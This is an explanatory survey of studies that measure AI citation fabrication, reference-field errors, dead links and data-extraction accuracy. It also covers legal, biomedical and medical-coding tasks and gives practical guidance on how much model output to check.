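The best evidence on successive generations of models comes from law. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected court filings that contained fabricated citations and inferred prompts that could have produced them. One prompt was a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees, with relevant supporting cases. The team gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

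More than 8,000 case citations were checked against two legal databases. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist, or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. For example, one document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Citations of real cases that don't support the argument weren't counted as hallucinated.

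The error rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is too large to put down to chance (*p* = 0.001). It may be partly because the models chose different cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it chose had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. But that version belongs to the family with the lowest error rate, so the obscurity of the cases doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

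Newer models also put more citations in each document, which raises the chance that at least one is hallucinated. The average over the whole experiment was about 11. Assuming independent errors, a document with 11 citations has a 13% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation if 1.23% of citations are hallucinated, and a 53% chance if 6.57% are.

It is unclear whether the 6.57% rate applies to references written from memory. The team's account, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describes the models as free-tier ChatGPT and doesn't say whether they could search. If the later models could search, their rate from memory may be higher than 6.57%. The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so they may be harder than those in ordinary legal drafting.

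Other comparisons between generations are mixed. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku, got worse between versions 3.5 and 4.5. Its error rate rose from 48.8% to 56.8% on Naser's strict threshold, and slightly on the lenient one. Model size is a more dependable guide. On the strict threshold, the larger model did better in both same-generation pairs that Naser tested. In the 26-model biomedical study, for every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references.

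That study, published in September 2026, also has the most recent figures. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference, and only 31.8% were correct in every field the study checked. Recent models therefore still invent references when they can't search. The study came out too early to cover models released in autumn 2026, and the mixed record of earlier generations is a reason not to assume that the next model will do better.

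### Reading the figures side by side

| Study | What the model had to do | Could it decline? | What counted as wrong | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List 10–30 papers related to a given one | No | No title more than 90% similar | 14–95% |
| Naser | List at least eight papers, or pick five from a list | Partly: told to cite only papers it was confident exist | Match score below 80 | 11–57% |
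| Zhao and colleagues | Write a paragraph with five or eight references | Not invited to | Match score below 60 (unresolved references not counted) | 16–55% |
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | Supply biomedical references | Two models did | Reference names no indexed paper | 10–98% |
| Liu and colleagues | Draft a court document | Free to choose how many cases to cite | No such case, or name and number don't match | 1–25% |

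Error rates were lowest in the task most like ordinary drafting, where the model could choose well-known cases and stop when it had enough. They were highest when weak models had to fill a quota. A strong model that adds a few famous methods papers to a review will probably have an error rate much closer to the low end. Someone who demands 30 papers from the past two years on a narrow topic should expect most of the references to be wrong, whichever model writes them.

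*LegalCiteBench* tested 21 models on naming the cases that a court had cited, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. This does not mean that 93% of the citations were fabricated, because a real and relevant case also counted against the model if the court had not cited it.

### Measuring the rate for one model and field

None of these studies is likely to match a given reader's model, subject and way of asking, so it can make sense to run a small test. The prompts should be ones the reader would really use, cover the usual mix of topics and publication years, and ask for a set number of references only if the reader's real requests do. The test should also use the reader's usual model version and settings, with search off, and the reader should check the log to confirm that no search took place.

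The tester should decide what counts as an error before looking up any references. Fabricated references and metadata errors should have separate categories, with a third for references that remain uncertain after a search in more than one database. The tester should also count refusals separately, because including them in the total makes the references look more reliable than they are.

If 25 prompts produce four references each and 12 of the 100 references are fabricated, the estimated fabrication rate is 12%. If the errors are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 20%.

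But errors tend to come in groups, because a model that has no information on a topic may invent every reference on it. If all 12 errors came from just three prompts, the tester has in effect found three bad prompts out of 25, and the interval widens to between 4% and 30%. In less extreme cases, the tester can resample whole prompts, as Zhao and colleagues did with their 144 questions. They drew questions at random, with repeats allowed, until they had a new set of 144, then recalculated the rate. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Using more prompts with fewer references each will usually narrow the interval.

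If you check 100 independent references and find none fabricated, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the seven untraced references in the running example is fabricated.

At three minutes per reference, a test of 100 takes five hours. That may be worthwhile for a library or journal that will handle thousands of references from the same model, provided it repeats the test when the model changes. It isn't worthwhile for the person with seven untraced references, who can look up all seven in 21 minutes.

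## Estimating errors in references found by search

In the running example, the AI system found the works cited in 11 of the 40 references by searching, then wrote the entries in its own words. These 11 could join the extracted values in the group that needs only a sample check if searching prevents enough errors. Search probably makes invented papers rare, provided that the model really searches, because the model no longer has to remember whether a paper exists. But about half of the entries that models write after a search still have something wrong or missing.

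### Half of the entries have a fault

In April 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with each company's own search tool switched on. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for each paper's BibTeX entry, a reference in a format that bibliography software can read. They compared nine fields of each entry with records from publishers and databases. If a paper had both a preprint and a published version, details from either counted as correct.

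The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. The average entry had about eight applicable fields, so if errors were independent, 23% of entries would have been fully correct. The actual share is higher because errors tend to occur in the same entries.

The models left out 10.1% of the fields and filled in another 6.3% incorrectly. A checker can spot a missing field more easily than a wrong one. Issue numbers were the least accurate field (72.0% correct), followed by DOIs (75.5%) and page numbers (77.5%).

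Titles were right only 80.6% of the time, even though the prompt contained the title. Most of the errors were small differences in wording or formatting. Accuracy for authors was higher, at 91.1%, but the main scoring compared only the first author's surname, which was also in the prompt. When the team required every surname to match, accuracy fell by 11 points to about 80%. Of the entries that failed only this stricter test, a third had a shortened author list, and about a quarter differed only in how a name was written, such as an accent or a prefix.

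### Popular papers and recent ones

The team divided the papers into highly cited ones from 2010–2022, little-cited ones from 2015–2025, and recent ones from 2025–2026.

| Papers | Fields right, all models | Entries fully right: GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 92.7% | 60.3% | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| Little cited | 82.0% | 42.7% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Recent | 65.0% | 23.0% | 28.8% | 39.3% |

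Rao and Callison-Burch take the drop of almost 28 points from popular to recent papers as evidence that the models still rely on memory when they search. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and still got 85.1% of the fields in those entries right.

Memory can't explain the whole drop, though. OpenAI gives GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as October 2024, so it should not have memorized any papers from 2025 or 2026. Yet its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers. The team thinks this is because search engines take time to index new papers. Whatever the cause, the newest entries in a list are the most likely to be wrong, just as they are when a model writes from memory. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for popular papers to 41.4% for recent ones.

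Gemini stayed much more accurate on recent papers, getting 83.4% of fields right compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude. It also consulted the fewest sources, typically eight per entry compared with 50 for GPT-5. So a long list of visited pages in the log is not evidence that the entry is accurate.

### The wrong paper or the wrong detail

One of the papers in the test was about where cancer returns after surgeons remove a kidney and ureter. GPT-5 returned an entry for a different paper on the same disease, with the same first author and year, so the title, journal, volume, pages and DOI were all wrong. A checker who confirmed only the first author and year would have passed it.

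Gemini made a much smaller mistake with a well-known paper on social networks. It got the title, authors, year and venue right but gave the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556, a range of the same length.

Small mistakes like Gemini's were far more common. Of the 2,793 entries, 895 had one or two faulty or missing fields, and another 463 had three or more but didn't clearly describe another paper. Only 14 entries (0.5%) counted as the wrong paper, and 11 of those were for medical or little-cited papers.

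The count of 14 may be too low, because an entry qualified only if at least three of its fields clearly came from another work. GPT-5's entry for the cancer paper had exactly three, the title, journal and DOI, because the grading software labelled the wrong volume, issue and pages as invented. Some of the 463 could also be wrong papers with fewer than three qualifying fields.

A more important limit is that every prompt named a real paper. A request for "recent work on kidney cancer recurrence" gives the model more opportunity to make mistakes, and this experiment didn't measure how often it would invent a paper in reply. Even at an error rate of 0.5%, a list of 40 references has an 18% chance of containing at least one entry for the wrong paper, if errors are independent.

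### Copying the database record

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried to repair the entries with clibib, their program for fetching publishers' records. They compared two ways of using it.

In the one-step version, GPT-5 and Claude could use clibib while they searched. The model had to find the paper's DOI or web address, look up the record and write the final entry. GPT-5's share of fully correct entries rose from 46.1% to 69.2%, and Claude's from 53.0% to 70.4%. But the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had previously been correct.

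In the two-step version, a program looked up the model's original entry in a database and checked that the two titles were similar enough. If they were, the model received both entries and an instruction to replace its own details with the database's, but no search tools. If the lookup failed, the original entry stayed unchanged. Across all three models, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the correct fields.

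The second step works well because most faulty entries are for the right paper. The publisher's record supplies the missing issue number or the correct pages, and the model has only one simple task. The second step is much less useful when the model has the wrong paper. The two-step version fully corrected 57.9% of the entries with one or two faults, but only two of the 14 entries for the wrong paper.

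The comparison probably makes the two-step version look better than it is. That version's program looked up each paper using the web address or DOI in the researchers' own dataset, while in the one-step version the model had to find the address itself. An ordinary user has no such dataset, and if the model supplies the DOI of a different paper, the program will fetch an accurate record of that paper instead.

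The results were graded against records from the same service that clibib uses, but this overlap probably doesn't explain the improvement. In the three subjects where the team had also consulted an independent database, field accuracy rose by 9.8 points, compared with 8.0 overall.

More than a fifth of the entries still had a fault after the second step. Some papers aren't in the databases, and in the one-step test about 11% of lookups found nothing, rising to 15% for recent papers. The model also still wrote the final entry, and it may be better to have a database export the entry instead. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an experiment by Szeider (2026) in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions. With web search, 28.2% of its entries were perfect, compared with 82.7% when a database exported the entries directly. When the model read the database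 record and retyped it, it dropped the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time.

A program also copies any mistakes in the record. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure how often that happens, but Xu and colleagues found sixteen published papers that cite a machine-learning method called AugMix under the wrong title. The likely source is OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button returns the same wrong title. Comparing the entry with OpenReview's record would therefore not have revealed the error.

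### Cited web addresses

AI systems often cite a web page instead of giving a formal reference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Eight were ordinary models with search, and two were *deep research agents*, which search many times and then write a long report. A program visited each address and, if the page was dead, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages. If it found none, the team called the address hallucinated.

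By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's addresses were hallucinated. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Dead addresses | Dead with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary search | 8.5% | 3.2% |

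The two agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models. This doesn't show that agents are worse in general. Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the average mostly reflects that one product, and OpenAI's agent did better than all four OpenAI search models in the test. All ten systems are at least a generation old.

A missing archive copy doesn't prove that a page never existed, because the Wayback Machine covers only part of the web and can easily miss a small site or a page that was online only briefly. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out addresses they couldn't classify. But counting real pages that the archive missed as nonexistent inflates the rates, so the true figures could be lower or higher.

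The pattern across a system's dead links is more informative than any one link. The four OpenAI search models cited about 110 dead addresses in total, and none had an archived copy. About two-thirds of the dead addresses cited by OpenAI's agent had one. A real search tool sometimes returns pages that have since disappeared, so a system whose dead addresses never have archived copies may be making them up.

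Some dead links come from the search tool rather than the model. In a larger test of three newer systems, the team collected 168,021 addresses from the search tools' own lists of sources, not from the text the models wrote. About 8% were dead. The rate varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three systems a small program that tests links, and let them replace broken ones before finishing their answers to 435 questions. Confirmed broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's own breakdown is a little less favourable to GPT-5.1. It classes 1.8% of that system's links as likely hallucinated and 0.6% as dead pages that once existed.

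The program also couldn't classify 10–20% of the addresses, usually because the site blocks automated visitors. When the team opened 600 unclassified addresses from the larger test in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, another 1–2% of all the addresses are dead. The program helps only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers didn't work.

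### The same models with and without search

The clearest way to measure what search contributes is to run the same model with and without it. Two studies did this and got very different results.

In Xu and colleagues' test of computer science references, the average share of invalid references was 52.7% with search off and 54.8% with it on. Seven of the 13 models did somewhat better with search and six did worse, but the difference was less than one percentage point for nine of the 13. The share of invalid references rose most for a ByteDance model (18.7 points) and GPT-5 (16.4 points), though the ByteDance figure is unreliable because the software couldn't read more than half of that model's answers.

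The search setting on the team's intermediary service may not have triggered a real search, so this result is probably not evidence that search is useless. A change of less than one point in most models is about what one would expect without a search. The setting also turned on step-by-step reasoning, so even a large change would have been hard to attribute to search.

*NitiBench+*, published in November 2026, avoids this problem because its researchers supplied the search tool and counted how often each model used it. They gave 33 models 500 cases from Thai courts and asked for the verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that applied. Each model answered once from memory and once with a tool that searched the statutes in force when the court decided the case. The researchers counted a citation as invented if it named a law that doesn't exist or a section the law doesn't have.

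When models cited law from memory, the proportion of sections that did not exist ranged from none of the 6,157 cited by Claude Fable 5.1 to 53.0% of those cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model. Across all the models, about four in five of the invented citations named a law that isn't in the statute book.

With the search tool, the 13 proprietary models and two open-weight DeepSeek models invented almost no citations. The strongest of these rarely invented sections even without the tool, so search made little difference for them. Its effect is clearer for GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which invented 11.1% of its citations from memory but almost none when it used the tool, about 16 times per case.

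Six small models had access to the same tool but still invented sections. The rate was 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, 19.4% for OpenThai 2.0 Legal, and between 2.0% and 23.8% for four other models trained on Thai text. Four of the six never used the tool, and a fifth used it in about one case in three. The sixth, Pathumma, searched 2.8 times per case, but its answers scored lower than when it answered from memory. So a model benefits from the tool only if it searches and can use what it finds.

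The researchers also graded the overall quality of the answers out of ten and found the same split. With the tool, the 27 other models scored between 0.21 and 2.60 points higher, while these six scored up to 0.31 points lower.

Users can't tell from a product's description whether the model will search, or even from how related models behave. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni searched 2.9 times per case, but OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a version of it with extra training on Thai legal text, never searched.

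| | Xu and colleagues | *NitiBench+* |
|---|---|---|
| What the models cited | Computer science papers | Sections of Thai law |
| How search worked | A setting on an intermediary service | A tool that the researchers supplied |
| Evidence that models searched | Weak | A count of searches for each model |
| Result with search | Little change for most models | Almost no invented citations from the stronger models, 2–24% from six that mostly didn't search |

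The *NitiBench+* result is the more trustworthy of the two, but it may not fully apply to research papers. Its tool searched a closed collection of real statutes, so everything it returned existed. The open web contains references that other people fabricated. Xu and colleagues found one in Google Scholar, a supposed 2018 paper on detecting tampered computer chips, which is listed only because other works cite it. They couldn't find the paper itself, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. A model could copy this reference from a genuine search result.

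A citation to a statute also has only two parts to get right, the name of the law and the section number, while the entry for a paper has up to nine. Search could therefore almost eliminate invented papers and still leave errors in half of the entries, the share that Rao and Callison-Burch found.

### Which references still need a full check

Finding references by search isn't enough by itself to justify checking only a sample of them. Search changes which error to look for, depending on what the log shows.

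| What the log shows | Main error to look for | How much to check |
|---|---|---|
| No search, or no search result that shows the work | Fabricated reference | Every reference |
| A search result shows the work, but the model wrote the entry | Wrong or missing details | Every field of every reference, newest first |
| A program copied the entry from a database record | A record for the wrong paper | Title, authors and year of every reference, and a sample of the other fields |
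| Only a web address | Dead or invented address | Every address, by program first, then by hand where the program can't decide |

Most of the faults are missing issue numbers, so someone who doesn't mind a few gaps could check the volume, issue and page numbers in only a sample of the entries. They would still need to check that every work exists and that its title, authors, year and venue are right, because a sample would probably miss a single wrong or invented paper.

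Copied records need less checking because the model could not have garbled the details. The program may still have looked up the wrong DOI, but comparing the title and authors with those of the intended paper will normally reveal this. None of these checks shows whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

At the average rate in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, five or six of the 11 references found by search in the running example would have at least one wrong or missing field. If all 11 are recent papers, closer to eight would. Checking all 11 by hand would take about 33 minutes. It would be quicker to find each paper's DOI on the publisher's page and have a program fetch the record, which would probably leave only one or two entries to complete by hand.

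## Estimating errors in data extracted from supplied documents

The common rule allows a sample check of extracted values because the model only had to copy them from the supplied document. Published tests partly support this reasoning. Strong models working from ordinary text seldom write something that the document doesn't contain, but they often miss information or pick the wrong passage. In the tests closest to the running example, roughly one value in ten was wrong or missing.

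### When a person checks the model's work

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues tested two extraction workflows during six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did all the extraction. Adjudicators compared the answers without knowing which workflow had produced each one. The test covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, about 148 per study.

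| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct elements | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the available data that the workflow found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the extracted data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In both workflows, about 1% of the extracted data was wrong, but more than 10% of the data that should have been extracted was missing. Perhaps the people verifying Claude's output compared each entry with the paper and spent less time looking for what Claude had left out.

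The 9% error rate is for data that a person had already checked, so a table straight from the model would presumably have more errors. But the three models (Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model should make fewer errors.

Extraction by hand, with its 11% error rate, is not a perfect standard. The adjudicators' standard also came from people, and the preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* calls it "enhanced human data extraction".

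The two workflows agreed on 77.2% of the elements. With error rates of 9% and 11%, both must have been right on at least 80% of them. So the adjudicators must have accepted two different answers for at least about 3% of the elements. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging agreement was partly subjective. Counting every difference from the AI's table as an error will therefore overstate the error rate.

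Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 17 seconds per element, though the teams found it hard to track time consistently. If the saving depends only on the number of elements, it would be about nine hours for a table of 2,000.

### An extraction tool on its own

In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit, a commercial tool, without a person correcting its answers. Elicit extracts data from uploaded papers into a table, with a supporting quotation and an explanation for each answer. The team compared its answers with data that people had extracted for seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences. The company behind Elicit gave the team free access to extra accounts but had no part in the study's design.

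For each variable, such as the species studied or whether the authors declared a conflict of interest, the team wrote a prompt and tried it on eight papers. They revised the prompt until Elicit got at least seven of the eight right, stopping after five rounds if it still fell short. Prompts for 70 of the 90 variables met this standard. When the team ran those 70 prompts on eight new papers from each review, only 48 met it again. Overall accuracy on the new papers was about 87%.

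Some decline was likely, because a tool can easily score well on eight papers by luck. A tool that gets a variable right 80% of the time has an even chance of scoring seven or eight out of eight on its first attempt, and revising the prompt gives it more attempts.

For 26 of the variables, two people also extracted the data independently. They disagreed on 1.9% of the 208 values in the new papers, while Elicit's answers differed from the answers those two people agreed on 10.6% of the time. The human rate is far below the 11% that Gartlehner and colleagues measured, probably because most of these variables were simple questions about whether a paper contained a particular statement.

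When other team members repeated the extraction from their own accounts, Elicit gave the same value in 476 of 536 cases but the same supporting quotation in only 200. The company then moved all users to a "high accuracy" mode, and the team ran the test a third time. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. Sixty answers had gone from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. The drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.053), but anyone who has tested a tool should test it again after an update, even one that the company presents as an improvement.

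Lagisz and colleagues also describe three smaller tests of Elicit. Helms Andersen and colleagues (2025) extracted 180 values from 30 health papers and found 91% of them correct. Accuracy was 100% for study design and participant characteristics, but 73% for questions specific to one review. They recorded five "hallucinations", a term they used for wrong labels and rounding as well as values absent from the paper. Lagisz and colleagues give this as 6%, but five is only 3% of 180, so the percentage must be of a smaller total.

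Bianchi and colleagues (2025) compared Elicit's answers with human ones for seven variables from 20 clinical trials. Elicit's answer differed significantly from the human one in 4% of cases, and in another 46% it was valid but lacked important details. The error rate was therefore 4%, or 50% if incomplete answers count as errors.

Spillas and colleagues (2025) judged Elicit about as good as people at extracting data from 33 fisheries papers. But they left out papers that didn't contain answers to the questions, so their test couldn't show how often Elicit makes up an answer when a paper doesn't give one.

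### Omissions and inventions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) counted omissions and inventions separately. The researchers gave four models 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. They compared 75 free-text answers from each model with the combined answers of three experts.

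| Model | Omissions | Inventions or distortions | Correct points that the experts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

The omission counts look alarming partly because a model had to cover everything that any of three experts had mentioned. The experts left out almost as many correct points that the models included. Most of the models' omissions were minor. The more serious ones concerned methods, such as failing to comment on the sample size.

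These counts also apply only to open questions. Two competent people will list different main limitations for the same study, but they should give the same number when asked how many patients were in its analysis. The result is therefore better evidence that strong models seldom invent data than that they omit something in nearly every cell.

Only the two smaller models invented information, and GPT-5 Nano's inventions were more serious. It misread a two-by-two table and criticised a study for lacking proper controls, although the study had them.

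The same experiment suggests why models miss things. A human reader had found 13 contradictions within the papers. When the models received whole papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of the 13, and the other two models found none. When they received only the relevant sections, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The researchers attribute the misses to the limits of the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. But they had chosen models whose windows could hold a whole paper, so a simpler explanation may be that the models overlooked details while answering 77 questions together.

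### Real text from the wrong place

For a question with one correct passage, the main risk is a misextraction. In *ConstructCIE*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 530 reports of accidents on US construction sites and asked them to copy out the text describing each cause. In one report, a worker riding in the back of a van was hit by loose tools and paralysed. The correct passage for the condition of the work equipment was "unsecured work tools".

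The team sorted the wrong answers by type. The table shows four of the models when they extracted all the causes together.

| Model | Text that isn't in the report | Real text, but the wrong passage | Too much or too little of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 28.8% | 38.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 14.9% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.7% | 43.4% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4% | 49.6% | 40.7% |

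These percentages are shares of each model's errors, so they can't be used as item error rates. If half of a model's answers were wrong and 2.4% of those errors were inventions, 1.2% of its answers would be inventions.

Many of the errors would also do little harm. The scoring for this table required an exact match, so an answer with one extra word counted as wrong. Qwen3.5-27B's average F1 score, which combines precision with completeness, was 48.0% for exact matches but 76.3% when an answer only had to include the key words.

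Breaking a task into smaller questions is not always safer. Asking about one cause at a time made the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B, much worse, and inventions then made up 87.4% of its errors. The two Qwen models hardly changed. This may be because most reports don't mention every type of cause. Only 6.4% mention management failures, for example. A weak model may be worse at recognizing that a cause is absent when the whole question is about that cause.

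### Tables and figures

*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the passages that a model quotes appear in the source. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from 2,000 climate papers, such as which atmospheric component a climate model uses, and quoted a supporting passage for each fact. Separate software converted the PDFs to text, and a program searched that text for each passage.

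| Similarity needed for a match | Passages not found | Not found, leaving out tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Most of the unmatched passages came from tables and figures. Acharya and colleagues attribute this largely to Gemini and the conversion software reading the same table differently, so a passage could match the page and still fail the test. An automatic search for quotations will therefore raise many false alarms on tables, and these results don't show how often Gemini invents table contents.

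The test can also miss serious errors. If a model changes 112 to 172 in a passage of 100 characters, the passage is still about 99% similar to the original.

Finding the passage is weak evidence that the extracted fact is right. According to an AI judge, the passage supported the fact in 94.1% of the original extractions. Removing the facts whose passages the program couldn't find raised this only to 94.4%. Having another model read each passage and reject unsupported facts raised it to 98.9%.

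That last figure might be too favorable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did both the rejecting and the judging. But in a sample checked by three annotators, a majority accepted 625 of the 631 facts that had survived every filter. The annotators also considered 79% of the facts Gemini rejected in the sample to be valid.

The climate study also shows how hard it is to measure omissions. For 139 of the papers, the authors had registered in a public database which climate models and experiments they used. Only about half of the registered items appear in the papers' text. The system found 90.3% of the items that do appear. It found 97.1% of the climate models but only 54.5% of the coordinated research activities. If the team had counted every registered item, and the system had found none of those missing from the text, the omission rate would have been about 54% instead of 10%.

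### Scans, sums, absent answers and long forms

Published error rates often leave out the hardest documents. Lagisz and colleagues excluded PDFs that Elicit couldn't read, usually old scans, and Helms Andersen and colleagues also excluded scans. Both tests would have excluded the five files that failed to open in the running example, along with the 100 values the model filled in from memory.

Lagisz and colleagues also left out the numbers used to calculate effect sizes, because these are often in tables and figures that their version of Elicit couldn't read. These numbers matter most for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. An accuracy of 87% for species names and funding statements is weak evidence of how accurately Elicit would extract them.

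Calculation can introduce further errors. In the cancer study, Gemini 2.5 Flash added up only some of the tissue sample counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included a statement that the numbers for some subgroups didn't add up to the total, although the numbers it gave did. The script in the running example is unlikely to make such mistakes, but its 120 percentages still depend on extracted inputs. If 6% of the inputs are wrong, and each percentage uses two of them, about 12% of the percentages will be wrong.

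When a paper doesn't contain the answer, the model may report something similar instead. Elicit often treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered their study plan in advance. It also sometimes reported conflict-of-interest statements in papers that had none. This second error is hard to spot in a table where most papers do have a statement.

Extraction can fail altogether when the form is long. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a 369-field form to complete from company financial reports. None produced a valid form for any of the seven reports. On a 13-field form for loan contracts averaging 137 pages, the four models that could open the files got 81–87% of the fields right. The length of the answer therefore seems to matter more than the length of the document. The running example, with 20 values per paper, is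 much closer to the easier 13-field form.

Of the 103 failures in the whole benchmark, 41 were empty replies, 31 had a stray comma that made the file unreadable to strict software, and 20 involved documents over Anthropic's 100-page limit. Failures like these waste time, but nobody will mistake them for data. With the companies' own settings for enforcing a format switched on, the share of valid forms fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the software rejected some forms as too complex.

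### Codes that are not in the text

Sometimes the table requires a code for something that the document describes only in words. For example, a hospital record may list "hypertension" when the table requires the code for hypertension in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms. The model can read the record, but it has to recall the code from memory, as it would a DOI.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three models on hospital discharge summaries with and without answer options. In one version of the task, the models found the medical terms and supplied the codes from memory. In another, a search program offered five possible codes for each term, and the model had to choose one.

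| Model | Codes that don't exist: from memory | With five options | Correct codes: from memory | With five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 0% | 72.3% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 0.003% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 0.003% | 72.2% | 19.6% |

Supplying the options almost eliminated invented codes but made the models much less accurate. If the right code wasn't among the five, a model that kept to the list could only choose a wrong one. Born and colleagues didn't try to optimise the search, so a better one might well improve accuracy a lot. Still, the result shows that models can be wrong very often even when they almost never invent codes.

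The accuracy figures need some caution. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used that product to create many of the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favours their own system. This bias doesn't affect the count of nonexistent codes, because anyone can check whether a code is in the catalogue.

The paper's main figure, that 20–55% of the codes were invalid, counts each distinct code once. If a model gives the correct code for hypertension 50 times and ten different invented codes once each, the invented codes make up 17% of its answers (10 of 60) but 91% of its distinct codes (10 of 11). Someone checking individual cells needs the share of all answers. Across all versions of the task without answer options, 10.9–19.3% of the codes given did not exist.

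A program can catch many invented SNOMED codes by verifying the final check digit, which is calculated from the other digits. Most of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. Comparing every code with the current catalogue also catches well-formed invented codes and codes no longer in use. Neither test can catch a real code for the wrong condition. Even when the researchers pointed to the exact phrase to code, only 35–52% of the real codes were correct.

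### Extraction and reference errors side by side

The table below puts the main extraction results next to two of the studies of references from the earlier sections.

| How the system produced the item | Study | What counted as an error | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference from memory | Xu and colleagues | No paper with a similar title | References | 14–95% |
| Reference found by search | Rao and Callison-Burch | Any wrong or missing detail | References | 49% |
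| Reference found by search | Rao and Callison-Burch | Wrong or missing detail | Single fields | 16% |
| Extraction, then a human check | Gartlehner and colleagues | Wrong or missing value | Data elements | 9% |
| Extraction with Elicit | Lagisz and colleagues | Different from the human answer | Values | 13–18% |
| Extraction with a quoted passage | Acharya and colleagues | Passage not found in the text | Passages | 6–8%, or about 1% without tables and figures |
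| Extraction with a quoted passage | Acharya and colleagues | Passage doesn't support the fact | Extracted facts | 6% |
| Copied text about accident causes | Nguyen and colleagues | Text not in the report | Errors | 2–87% |
| Code recalled from memory | Born and colleagues | Code doesn't exist | Codes | 11–19% |

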